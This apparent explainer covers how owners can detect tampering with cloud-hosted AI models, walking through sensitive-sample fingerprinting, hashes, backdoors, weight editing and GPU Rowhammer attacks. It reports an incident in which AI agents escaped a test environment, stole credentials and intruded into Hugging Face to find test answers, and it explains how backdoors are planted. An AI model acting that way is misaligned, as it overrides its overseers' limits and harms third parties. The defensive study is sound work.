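# Checking whether a cloud-hosted AI model has been altered since it was uploaded

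## What does it mean to verify a model that someone else hosts?

Verifying a cloud-hosted AI model means checking that the model answering queries on a cloud company's machines is the one its owner uploaded. Owners need this check because few organisations can run large models on their own hardware. A hospital might take a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that can be reused for many tasks), adapt it to draft letters to patients, and upload the result to a cloud service. From then on, the hospital can use the model only by sending text and reading the replies. If somebody changes the model after the upload, the hospital cannot inspect the hosted files to find the change.

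In this field, tampering means any change to the hosted model that the owner did not authorise, such as planting misbehaviour or substituting a cheaper, compressed copy. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed a way to detect such changes from outside. The owner builds a few inputs, called sensitive samples, on which the model's output shifts noticeably when its internal numbers change, then compares the hosted model's outputs on them with those of a trusted copy. The paper tested this method on image classifiers. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to large language models, where even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question.

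### From the owner's disk to the API

In the 2018 version, the owner checks a model that a cloud provider hosts for end users. Real arrangements can involve more parties. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which a developer makes the model, an agent sells access to it without seeing its internals, a provider such as Amazon or Google hosts it, and clients pay to query it. Any of them may want to check that the model is intact, so *PublicCheck* adds an independent server as a verifier. The server receives the original model from the developer, keeps a large pool of test inputs with the correct answers, and gives a few (around seven in the experiments) to anyone who wants to run a check. Each user's set works only once, so the provider cannot learn the inputs and prepare for them. Clients can then check the model without relying on the provider's word,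 but they have to trust the verifier. Bai and colleagues also assume a trusted third party of this kind.

With Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, the owner places the model's files in Amazon's storage system and then starts an import job. According to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, these files must include at least the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer's files. A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model takes in and produces.

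Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A toy spam filter might score an email by adding 2 points for each exclamation mark and 5 for each mention of a lottery. Its weights are 2 and 5. If someone quietly changes the 5 to a 0, the filter lets lottery scams through but otherwise works as before. Bedrock accepts text models with less than 200 gigabytes of weights, which is up to roughly 100 billion numbers at two bytes each.

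A model's behaviour depends on its configuration file as well as its weights. This file holds settings such as the number of layers. When owners import Llama 3 models, AWS overrides a setting for handling long texts. AWS documents this change, and it is probably harmless, but it means that the same weights can behave differently on AWS than elsewhere.

To answer queries, the provider copies the model's weights into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. This happens more than once. AWS's *Invoke your imported model* explains that the service removes inactive models from its hardware and restores them at the next call. Serving software groups queries from many customers and runs them together, and an API (the interface through which programs send queries) returns the answers and tracks usage for billing. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey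 of security research on such services, calls the API the customer's "only window" on what the provider actually served. The owner controls the copy on the disk and sees the answers at the API. Between them are the network, storage and GPU memory, and a change at any of these points can alter the model that answers.

### What the answers contain

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test prompt for which the next token is "Yes" with probability 60%, "Sure" with 30% and "No" with 10%.

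Several settings change the draw without touching a single weight. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If the old probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the new ones are

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / (p₁^β + p₂^β + …),

where β is the old temperature divided by the new one. Halving the temperature makes β equal to 2, and squaring and rescaling turns 60, 30 and 10 into about 78, 20 and 2. Doubling the temperature gives about 47, 33 and 19.

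Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, "No" drops out, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure" rescale to 67% and 33%. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.8, that group is also "Yes" and "Sure". If "Yes" had a probability of 95%, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, while top-k would still keep two.

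Language models are harder to check than image classifiers because their answers to the same query can vary. An image classifier ordinarily gives the same label for the same picture, so one wrong label on a test image is evidence of a change. An unaltered language model with the original probabilities above answers "No" to one query in ten, so a host that has altered the model can attribute a strange answer to chance.

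How much a checker can learn also depends on access. White-box access means seeing the model's weights, intermediate values and gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a given weight changed slightly. In the spam filter, an email that mentions a lottery three times has a gradient of 3 for the lottery weight, so its score moves three points for every point of change in that weight. This makes it a good email for testing whether that weight has changed, while an email that doesn't mention a lottery has a gradient of zero and would never reveal the change.

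Black-box access means sending the model an input and reading its output. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both generated text and output probabilities as black-box information, but probabilities can reveal changes that the text doesn't show. He et al. distinguish an API that returns a probability for every class, one that returns the top few labels, and one that returns only the best label. If the model's confidence that a picture shows a cat drops from 93% to 88%, the first API reveals the change and the last does not. Bedrock can return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for imported models. Bai et al. and Hu et al. assume a more limited API that returns only text.

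The owner has white-box access to the reference model, the trusted copy it kept, and black-box access to the hosted copy through the API. With sensitive samples, the owner uses the reference model's gradients to build good tests, then runs them on the hosted copy.

### Why a matching hash is not enough

The standard tool for checking files in computer security is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the hash depends on the entire contents of the file, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. For example, SHA-256, a widely used function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) specifies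 hash functions for detecting whether a message has changed since someone computed its hash.

If the owner hashes the weights file before upload and later gets the same hash for another file, the two files are, for practical purposes, identical bit for bit. Changing even one weight among 100 billion would change the hash, and no test of outputs is nearly that sensitive. But a hash does not measure how much has changed, and saving the same numbers in a different file format produces an entirely different hash. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is not yet public whether any hash functions are affected.

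The bigger problem is that the provider, not the owner, chooses which file to hash, and He and colleagues give this as their reason for going beyond hashes. A provider could keep both the original model and a compressed copy, and run the compressed copy on its GPUs. If the owner asked for a hash or a download, the provider could use the original, and either check would pass. Every answer to every user would still come from the compressed copy. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a dishonest provider can publish a false hash.

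This argument applies only if the host is dishonest or an intruder controls what the host reports. With an honest host, hashes are quite useful. *BadEngram* (2026) includes a verifier that checks every model file against a signed list of hashes before loading, which catches changes made in transit but not changes made after the check. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware about what a machine loaded, is meant to cover part of the problem of a dishonest host as well.

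Sensitive samples test the model that answers API queries, regardless of which file the host has on its disk. The owner uploads a model with weights θ, and the provider serves one with weights θ′. The owner computes the reference model's output f_θ(v) on a test input v, sends v to the API, and receives f_θ′(v). The test inputs and their reference outputs form the model's fingerprint. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, a mismatch means that something has changed. A match is weaker evidence, since different weights can give the same outputs on a handful of inputs.

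Ordinary inputs would make a poor fingerprint. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a secret trigger. The model can still answer normal inputs correctly, and the owner does not know the trigger. Sending many ordinary pictures may eventually expose a change, as He, Zhang and Lee acknowledge in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, but the owner pays for every query.

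A provider can use a version of the two-file trick against output checks if it recognises the test inputs, answering those from the original model and everyone else from the altered one. He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues therefore want test inputs that look like normal traffic. The hash argument shows only that a dishonest host has to work harder to fool output checks, because it must pick out the tests from everything else its customers send.

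### Unaltered, derived or safe

The word "fingerprint" is also used in disputes over who owns a model. Ownership fingerprinting is used to check whether one model descends from another, protected model, usually because the owner suspects theft. Tamper detection instead checks whether the hosted model is still exactly the one the owner uploaded.

Suppose a rival steals the hospital's model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new data) and sells it. An ownership test should still recognise the model, while a tamper check should report that it has changed, so a good test for one purpose is a bad test for the other. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) criticises an earlier method, TRAP, because it verifies exact identity and so misses derivatives that are fine-tuned or quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight). Someone checking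 for tampering would want the test to reject those derivatives.

Ownership methods test for features that survive modification. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of derived models to keep probability patterns similar to their source's. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the ownership signal carried over to a student model, one trained to imitate another model's outputs, even when only 5% of the student's training data came from the subject area that held the signal. A student has its own weights, so a host could replace the hospital's model with such a student and pass the ownership test with a completely different file.

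There is also some room for disagreement about "exactly". For He and colleagues the question is whether θ′ equals θ. Zhou and colleagues define what they call service integrity by behaviour instead, and ask that for every input x in the customer's workload

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε,

where M*(x) is the distribution of outputs from the model the customer contracted for, S(x) is the distribution from the service, D is an agreed measure of distance, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. They add a separate condition on honest billing. Under the behavioural condition a host could quantize the weights if the outputs barely moved. Under the stricter one it could not. An owner should settle which of these it wants before choosing a test, because a very sensitive test will flag changes that no user would ever notice.

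Neither tamper detection nor ownership fingerprinting shows whether the model is safe. If the hospital's model had a backdoor before the upload, a faithful host will serve it with the backdoor, and the tamper check will correctly pass. Tamper detection can help the hospital determine whether its earlier safety tests still apply, since they cover only the weights that were tested. Even small changes can invalidate those tests. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and found that even well-meant fine-tuning weakened safety. Hu and colleagues warn that a tampered model can still look normal on standard benchmarks, so rerunning them might not alert the hospital.

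## Who could alter a model after upload, and what would they change?

Anyone who can write to a model on the network, in storage or in GPU memory can alter it. He et al. make no assumption about how an attacker gets in or how much of the model changes, because their test uses only the model's outputs. The route still matters to the owner because it determines whether a file check would catch the change. A file check compares the hosted file's hash with the one the owner recorded before upload.

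### During the transfer

An attacker can alter a model on its way to the cloud only by controlling part of the network path or exploiting a flaw in the upload interface. He and colleagues describe a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts the upload and passes on a version with a backdoor. An honest provider will detect the change if it checks the file against a hash supplied by the owner. If the provider computes a hash only after the file arrives, it records the hash of the altered file, and every later comparison passes.

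An attacker can also get the wrong model into a pipeline without intercepting anything or breaking into a system. Many organisations start from a model that somebody else published on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, and their software fetches that model by name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that when an author's account disappears, someone else can take the author's name. An attacker can then publish a different model under that name, and software that doesn't check the file's hash will download and deploy it.

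### In storage

Anyone with write access to a storage account or repository can replace the models in it. Outsiders usually get that access through a software flaw or stolen credentials. A hash check detects the replacement unless the intruder can also change the recorded hash, so owners should keep their own copy of the hash somewhere else.

Hugging Face has reported intruders in its systems at least twice. *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) covers a breach of Spaces, the part of the site where users share AI apps. The company suspected that the intruders had accessed some of the apps' secrets, which are credentials for other services. That breach involved credentials rather than altered models, but anyone with a stolen credential that has write permission could replace a model while appearing to be its owner.

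The break-in of July 2026 went much further. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while it was testing their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models had inferred that the site might host solutions to the test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents got in through the system that processes users' datasets, collected credentials there, and used them to move through the company's internal network.

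Hugging Face says that the agents did not alter any hosted models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. The fuller account eleven days later said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

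The checks behind these statements differ in strength. The agents had gained write access to source control, the system where Hugging Face keeps its own code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), investigators looked for unauthorised changes to that code and found none. They also compared the company's published packages and container images (bundles of software that a server runs) with their expected hashes, and everything matched. This ordinary file check is good evidence about the software. The finding for the models, that there was no evidence of tampering, is weaker than a match between every hosted file and a hash from before 9 July would be.

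In July, noze noted that the account came from the victim, Hugging Face, and still lacked independent forensic confirmation, although the company had outside specialists helping it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that finding no unauthorised package does not mean the agents couldn't have made one. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secret that contained 136 keys. The agents apparently wanted test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's weights, but an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried.

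### Other customers on the same machines

Cloud providers run many customers' models on shared machines, so an attacker may need only an ordinary account and a flaw in the isolation between customers. In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz demonstrated this on Hugging Face's live service. Some model files can contain program code as well as weights, and the server runs that code when it loads the model. Wiz uploaded such a model, used it to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and found credentials there that gave access to other parts of the system. Hugging Face scanned uploaded files and labeled the dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

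Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models, and The Information reported that it could also have edited them. Wiz describes altering only its own model, and it worked with Hugging Face to fix the problem, so this was a demonstration on a real service, with no victim. Of these cases, it is the closest to the hospital's worry, because a customer with an ordinary account could have changed another customer's model.

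If such an attacker edited the stored weights, a file check would detect it, but Wiz also found a weakness that this check would miss. Several customers' container images sat in one shared registry, and Wiz could overwrite any of them. An attacker who changes the software around a model can change its answers without changing the weights file. Wiz built something similar for its own model by modifying the code that handled the model's results. The model answered ordinary questions as usual but ran a command when the input contained a chosen keyword.

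He and colleagues leave this kind of change out of their threat model. They consider changes to a model's parameters and rely on other protections, such as secure areas inside a processor, to ensure that the code runs correctly. An output check might still catch altered software if the alteration changes the outputs for the test inputs. In Wiz's example, a test input would have to include the keyword.

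### Insiders and the provider

An employee or contractor who administers the cloud company's storage system can replace a model with ordinary tools, and may also be able to edit the logs and the recorded hash. A file check still works if the owner holds the original hash and someone other than the insider computes the new one.

How much one person can do depends on how broadly the company grants permissions. According to noze, a single misconfigured shared credential at Hugging Face gave administrator control over several internal clusters of machines. Outside AI agents exploited it in July 2026, but an employee who held it would have had the same control.

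The provider as a company has the most access, and a file check that relies on its word can't be trusted to reveal changes the provider itself makes. He et al. expect the provider's motive to be money. A provider that serves a smaller model uses less storage and computing power while charging the same price. It may also change a model by accident, through a fault in its serving software. In either case, the owner would see answers that don't match the reference model's.

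### In GPU memory

A file check cannot catch a change to the copy in the GPU's memory, because the file on the disk stays intact.

Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, can cause such a change. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip a bit, even without permission to write there. Researchers had long known that this worked on ordinary computer memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it on a GPU, an Nvidia A6000.

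*GPUHammer* reports eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four memory banks it targeted. According to SecurityWeek, a single flip could cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to 0.1%. The classifiers sorted pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection that usually has 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is about what random guessing would achieve.

The reason is the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, and the value is

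(−1)^sign × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14 and m = 0. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes e to 30 and the weight to 32,768. A weight that large can dominate everything else the model computes.

The attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible where a provider lets customers take turns using one GPU. Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair flipped bits. Lin and colleagues found that ECC stops their attack but slows the GPU by up to 10%.

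In 2026 the same three researchers and Aditya Rajeev presented a stronger attack, GPUThor, which according to CyberInsider (2026) causes up to 23,500 times as many flips. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives a range of 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards with ECC switched off. With ECC on there were far fewer, but some still got past it. This type of ECC can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere in the block, and the hardware then changes the wrong bit and reports no problem. The researchers produced two such errors. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that on a GPU serving a model, such an error could leave a wrong weight that nobody finds.

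Doing this quietly would be difficult because the attack forced an A6000 with ECC to reset every two hours, and the card marked itself as defective within a day. More worryingly, GPUThor can corrupt the tables that control which parts of memory each program may use, giving the attacker read and write access to all of it. The attacker could then, in principle, write chosen values into a model's weights, which is much more useful for sabotage than flipping bits at random.

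GPUThor probably isn't an immediate danger to most hosted language models. The four vulnerable GPUs are workstation cards, though some clouds rent them out, and the researchers found no bit flips in HBM, the memory used on the largest data-centre GPUs. However, The Next Web relays a report that the takeover could work on one server GPU, the A100. The team told Nvidia about the attack in April 2026, and later told Google, Microsoft and AWS. They held back publication until Nvidia issued new guidance in August. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor altered a real customer's model.

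A change in GPU memory also disappears when the provider reloads the model from disk. On a service like Bedrock, which removes idle models from its hardware, the evidence could be gone before the owner checks.

### What the changes do to outputs

Someone who can alter a model still has to decide what to change. If they plant a backdoor, then in He and colleagues' notation the altered model f_θ′ satisfies f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for a normal input x, but

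f_θ′(x + Δ) ≠ f_θ(x + Δ)

when the input also contains the trigger Δ. They give the example of a face recognition system in which the trigger is a particular pair of glasses. The system recognises everyone correctly until someone puts the glasses on, and then it identifies the wearer as one chosen person. Anyone with a pair could get through a door that opens for that person.

Backdoors can be very small. *BadEngram* planted one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model, by changing 0.019% of its parameters. The attack trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, and penalises departures from its normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model complied with 47.8% and 64.0% of requests when they contained the trigger, and 0.9% and 0.0% when they didn't. A safety test that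 doesn't include the trigger would therefore find almost nothing wrong. This was a laboratory demonstration that assumed the victim would load the altered file, and it did not involve breaking into a hosted service.

Targeted errors need no trigger. He et al. imagine a traffic-sign classifier that always reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 and gets every other sign right. An owner could discover this with ordinary inputs, but might need a lot of them. Suppose the altered class makes up 1% of ordinary inputs. The chance that n random inputs all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 queries. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 queries, and a rarer class would take more.

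The language-model equivalent is editing a single fact. An attacker might change the hospital's model so that it gives the wrong maximum dose for one drug, and leave everything else alone. Such edits are possible because some layers of a language model behave roughly like a lookup table. A pattern that represents the subject, called the key k, goes in, and a pattern that represents a fact about the subject comes out. If W is the layer's matrix of weights, the output is Wk. To get a new output v* for this key, an editor can replace W with

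W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v*. For any input u at right angles to k (kᵀu = 0), the added term is zero and the output does not change. Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to k, so edits tend to slightly change the outputs for related subjects too. *BadEngram* describes two earlier attacks, BadEdit and MEGen, that planted backdoors by editing layers of this kind.

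General fine-tuning usually changes many weights by small amounts, and it can shift the model's outputs on many subjects at once, including ones the new training data didn't cover. An attacker can use it to make a model worse overall or to remove its safeguards. An engineer who fine-tunes a model without asking its owner may mean well, but the change still counts as tampering.

Compression changes nearly every weight but is meant to keep the outputs the same. Quantization from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink a model with 100 billion weights from 200 gigabytes to about 50, so it could fit on fewer GPUs. Pruning saves space by removing weights that contribute little. In one example cited by He and colleagues, a combination of such techniques made VGG-16, an image classifier, 49 times smaller and lowered its accuracy by 0.33%. A customer who ran the usual accuracy test would have trouble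 distinguishing such a small drop from chance variation.

Replacing the whole model with a cheaper one saves the most money. The new model may have fewer layers and share no weights with the original. It can still give the same answers to easy questions, so a customer may notice only that it does worse on hard ones.

*SDBF*, a 2025 paper on detecting altered classifiers, divides tampering into injecting harmful behaviour and reducing resources. The motive affects what a checker should look for. A saboteur typically wants to change the model's output a lot on a few inputs and not at all on the rest. Bit flips that wreck a classifier are an exception, and the first few users would notice them. A provider that is cutting costs wants no visible change, but can't avoid small changes on almost all inputs.

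## How does a sensitive sample reveal a changed model?

A sensitive sample reveals a changed model because its output depends unusually strongly on the model's weights. The owner doesn't know which weights an attacker will change, so testing for one particular change would be of little use. In a 2018 preprint, revised in 2019, He and colleagues instead looked for inputs whose outputs respond to weight changes in general.

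### A model with two weights

Take a classifier that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

f = w₁·relu(x₁) + w₂·relu(x₂).

The function relu(x) returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Each relu term here is a neuron, a unit in a neural network that passes a number on to the next layer. A neuron that passes on zero is called inactive. The weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the classifier outputs "yes" if f is above 2.05 and "no" otherwise.

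Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to w₂, which becomes −0.7, and the owner tests the input (1, −0.5). The original model gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, and the altered model gives the same result, 2 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 2. The second neuron is inactive for this input, so the model multiplies w₂ by zero, and no change to w₂ would affect this output.

The input (1.2, 0.4) is better at revealing the change. On this input, the original model gives 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.00 and the altered one gives 2.4 − 0.28 = 2.12. An API that returns the number shows the difference directly. One that returns only the label also shows it, because 2.12 is above the threshold and the answer flips from "no" to "yes".

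Not every change to w₂ would flip the label, though. Adding 0.1 would have raised the output to 2.04 without changing the label. Subtracting 0.3 would have lowered the output to 1.88, which is still a "no". To catch that change from labels alone, the owner would need another input whose output starts slightly above the threshold, such as (1.25, 0.4), where the output would fall from 2.10 to 1.98.

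### From weight changes to a sensitivity score

A real classifier has one output for each class, f₁ to f_r, and far more weights. He and colleagues write W for the weights the owner wants to monitor and Δw for the attacker's change to them. The ideal test input would maximise the total squared change in the outputs,

Σᵢ (fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x))².

The owner can't compute this without knowing Δw. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by using its slope there, separates what the owner knows from what only the attacker knows:

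fᵢ(W + Δw, x) = fᵢ(W, x) + ∇fᵢ(W, x)·Δw + O(‖Δw‖²).

Here ∇fᵢ is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights, and the last term stands for an error that shrinks with the square of the change's size. For a small change, output i therefore moves by about ∇fᵢ·Δw. The owner can compute ∇fᵢ from the reference model, and it depends on the input x. He and colleagues drop the unknown Δw and define the sensitivity of an input as the sum of the squared lengths of these gradients:

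S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(W, x)‖² = ‖∂f/∂W‖²_F.

The right-hand side is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table of gradients with a row for each output and a column for each weight.

In the two-weight model, the gradient is (relu(x₁), relu(x₂)). The input (1, −0.5) has a gradient of (1, 0) and a sensitivity of 1, while (1.2, 0.4) has a sensitivity of 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.6. The gradient also correctly predicts the earlier result that adding 0.3 to w₂ moves the output by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

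### An average, not a guarantee

Dropping Δw has a cost. He and colleagues treat the squared output change as proportional to S, but for any particular change it also depends on direction. For a single output,

(∇f·Δw)² = ‖∇f‖² × ‖Δw‖² × cos²φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the attacker's change. If the two are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the output doesn't move at all, to first order, however large S is.

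What S does measure is an average. If Δw is equally likely to point in any direction in a space of s weights, the average squared change in the outputs is about

‖Δw‖² × S / s.

*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves the general rule. If J is the table of gradients and u is a random direction of length 1 with s entries, then ‖Ju‖² equals the trace of JᵀJuuᵀ. Because all directions are equally likely, uuᵀ averages to the identity matrix divided by s, so ‖Ju‖² averages to the sum of the squared entries of J divided by s.

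For the input (1.2, 0.4), a random weight change of length 0.3 shifts the output by about 0.27 (root mean square). Adding 0.3 to w₁ moves the output by 0.36, while adding 0.3 to w₂ moves it by 0.12. If the attacker adds 0.3 to w₂ and subtracts 0.1 from w₁, the effects cancel and the output stays at exactly 2.00.

To first order, the score S limits the change in the outputs to at most √S × ‖Δw‖. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same norm to limit how far a language model's token probabilities can move. But a tamper check needs a minimum change in the outputs, which S doesn't provide. An input with a higher score can even be a worse test for a given change. For example, the input (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 4, well above 1.6, but it would never reveal a change to w₂ because its second neuron is inactive.

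In large networks, the effect of a change in a particular direction can differ widely from the average. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) measured this difference for image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. Based on the gradients, a change in the most sensitive direction should move the output about 130 to 220 times as far as an equally large change in a random direction. The paper varied the input's pixels rather than the network's weights, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the mathematics is the same. An attacker's change is not random, because training pushes it towards some goal, so it might move a given test input's output much more or much less than the average. Any output check can therefore miss some altered models.

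Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested how soon the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. For most images, the encoder's response differed from the prediction by more than 10% before the average pixel had changed by one brightness level out of 256. If the approximation is similarly limited for changes to weights, S could be a poor guide to all but tiny changes.

This is less of a problem for weights in the last layer, which He and colleagues monitored. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying the previous layer's neuron outputs by weights and adding the products. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) write the shift in a class's logit as δ·a, where δ is the change in that class's weights and a is the list of neuron outputs. This formula is exact for a change of any size, as long as the earlier layers stay the same.

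The logits then pass through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The approximation isn't exact for these probabilities, but the formula for S becomes easy to interpret. In a classifier with two classes, one of which has probability p, the sensitivity to the last layer's weights (leaving out the constant terms called biases) is

S = 4p²(1 − p)² × ‖a‖².

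An input therefore scores highly if it activates the previous layer strongly and leaves the model undecided. The first factor falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to about 0.0004 at p = 99%, which is more than 600 times smaller. A trained classifier is confident about most ordinary photographs, which helps explain why they make poor tests.

### Building one sample

The owner finds an input with a high score by gradient ascent, starting from an ordinary image and repeatedly nudging its pixels in the direction that increases S most quickly. Each step requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the weights to compute S, then with respect to the pixels to find the direction.

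He and colleagues require every pixel to stay in the valid range from 0 to 255, and the image to stay close to the original so that the host can't easily recognise it as a test. After every step, the procedure clips pixel values that have left the range, so a value of 262 becomes 255. This clipping is a projection, so the procedure is called projected gradient ascent. To keep the image close to the original, the procedure checks the distance between them before each step and stops when it exceeds a threshold ε, or after 1,000 steps. The final distance can therefore exceed ε by up to one step.

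The distance that worked best was relative: the size of the alteration divided by the size of the original image.

In the two-weight model, the sensitivity is x₁² + x₂² when both inputs are positive, and the uphill direction is (2x₁, 2x₂). Starting from (1, ⅓), one step of size 0.1 leads to (1.2, 0.4), the input that revealed the tampering. Starting from (1, −0.5), the uphill direction is (2, 0), and the same step leads to (1.2, −0.5). The sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.44, but the second neuron remains inactive, and further steps will never activate it. The starting point can therefore determine which weights the finished sample can test.

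The aims of high sensitivity and natural appearance conflict. When He and colleagues removed the distance limit and let the search run for 50,000 steps on a face image, sensitivity rose and then levelled off while visible artifacts built up. With the limit in place, they judged the images very similar to the originals. Wang and colleagues, however, used a measure of how different two images look to people and found that only 1% of sensitive samples met their standard for a natural appearance, although the individual pixels had changed little.

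Sensitive samples resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. But the answer to a sensitive sample can be right or wrong, as long as the reference model gives it reliably and an altered model does not.

Each sample took He and colleagues an average of 3.2 seconds on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Wang and colleagues needed much longer for face images on their own equipment: 2,965 seconds for 100 samples, plus 725 seconds to pick the best ten. Both times are manageable for an owner who does this once per model.

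### Choosing samples that cover different neurons

One sample usually leaves many neurons inactive, and changing the weights leading out of an inactive neuron can't affect the model's output for that sample. He et al. derive this from the chain rule. If a neuron passes on α, the gradient for a weight leading out of it is α times another factor, so the gradient is zero when α is zero.

They therefore generate a large pool of samples and pick a few that activate as many different neurons as possible between them. They call this Maximum Active-Neuron Cover. Finding the very best set is a well-known hard problem, since the number of possible combinations grows enormously with the size of the pool, so they use a greedy method:

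1. Record which neurons each sample in the pool activates.
2. Choose the sample that activates the most neurons.
3. Cross those neurons off the list.
4. Choose the sample that activates the most neurons still on the list, and repeat until the set is large enough.

In the paper's example, three candidate samples would activate 4, 8 and 3 new neurons, and the method picks the one that activates 8. This greedy method can miss the best combination of samples, but it always activates at least 63% as many neurons as that combination would.

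On a face recognition model, ten samples chosen in this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%, and the other 800 stayed inactive on all ten images. An attacker who changed only the weights leading out of those 800 neurons would pass this check, but would have to know or guess which neurons they were. Activating a neuron also doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a change to its weights. The input (1.2, 0.4) activates both neurons in the two-weight model, but it still missed the attack in which two changes cancelled out.

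A second sample would help there. That attack changes the weights to 1.9 and −0.7, which lowers the output for (1, −0.5) from 2.0 to 1.9. This input did not reveal the first attack, but it reveals this one if the API returns numbers.

### Tests against four attacks

In 2019 He and colleagues tested fingerprints against four kinds of tampering:

- **Backdoor:** they retrained part of VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recognition model, so that it misidentified every face that came with a trigger.
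- **Stop sign, any error:** they fine-tuned a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier on corrupted data until it misread 98.6% of stop signs.
- **Stop sign, chosen error:** they made the same classifier read 87.3% of stop signs as a speed limit of 100 km/h.
- **Compression:** they reduced the weights of a seven-layer classifier for everyday objects from 32 bits to 8, then retrained it to recover its accuracy, which ended up at 86.94% compared with 87.59% before.

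The experiment assumed the least informative kind of API, one that returns only the top label. A check detected the change if the altered model and the reference model gave different labels to at least one sample in the fingerprint. Fingerprints were chosen from a pool of 500 sensitive samples, and the experiment was repeated 10,000 times. The missing rate is the share of checks in which the altered model passed.

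| Attack | Missing rate, 1 sample | 3 samples | 8 samples | Ordinary images needed to miss only 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 38 |
| Stop sign, any error | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 166 |
| Stop sign, chosen error | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 155 |
| Compression | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% | 252 |

For the first three attacks, three sensitive samples replaced 38 to 166 ordinary images. The largest reduction He and colleagues report is a factor of 103, for the chosen stop-sign error at a missing rate of one in 100 million, where three samples replaced 309 images.

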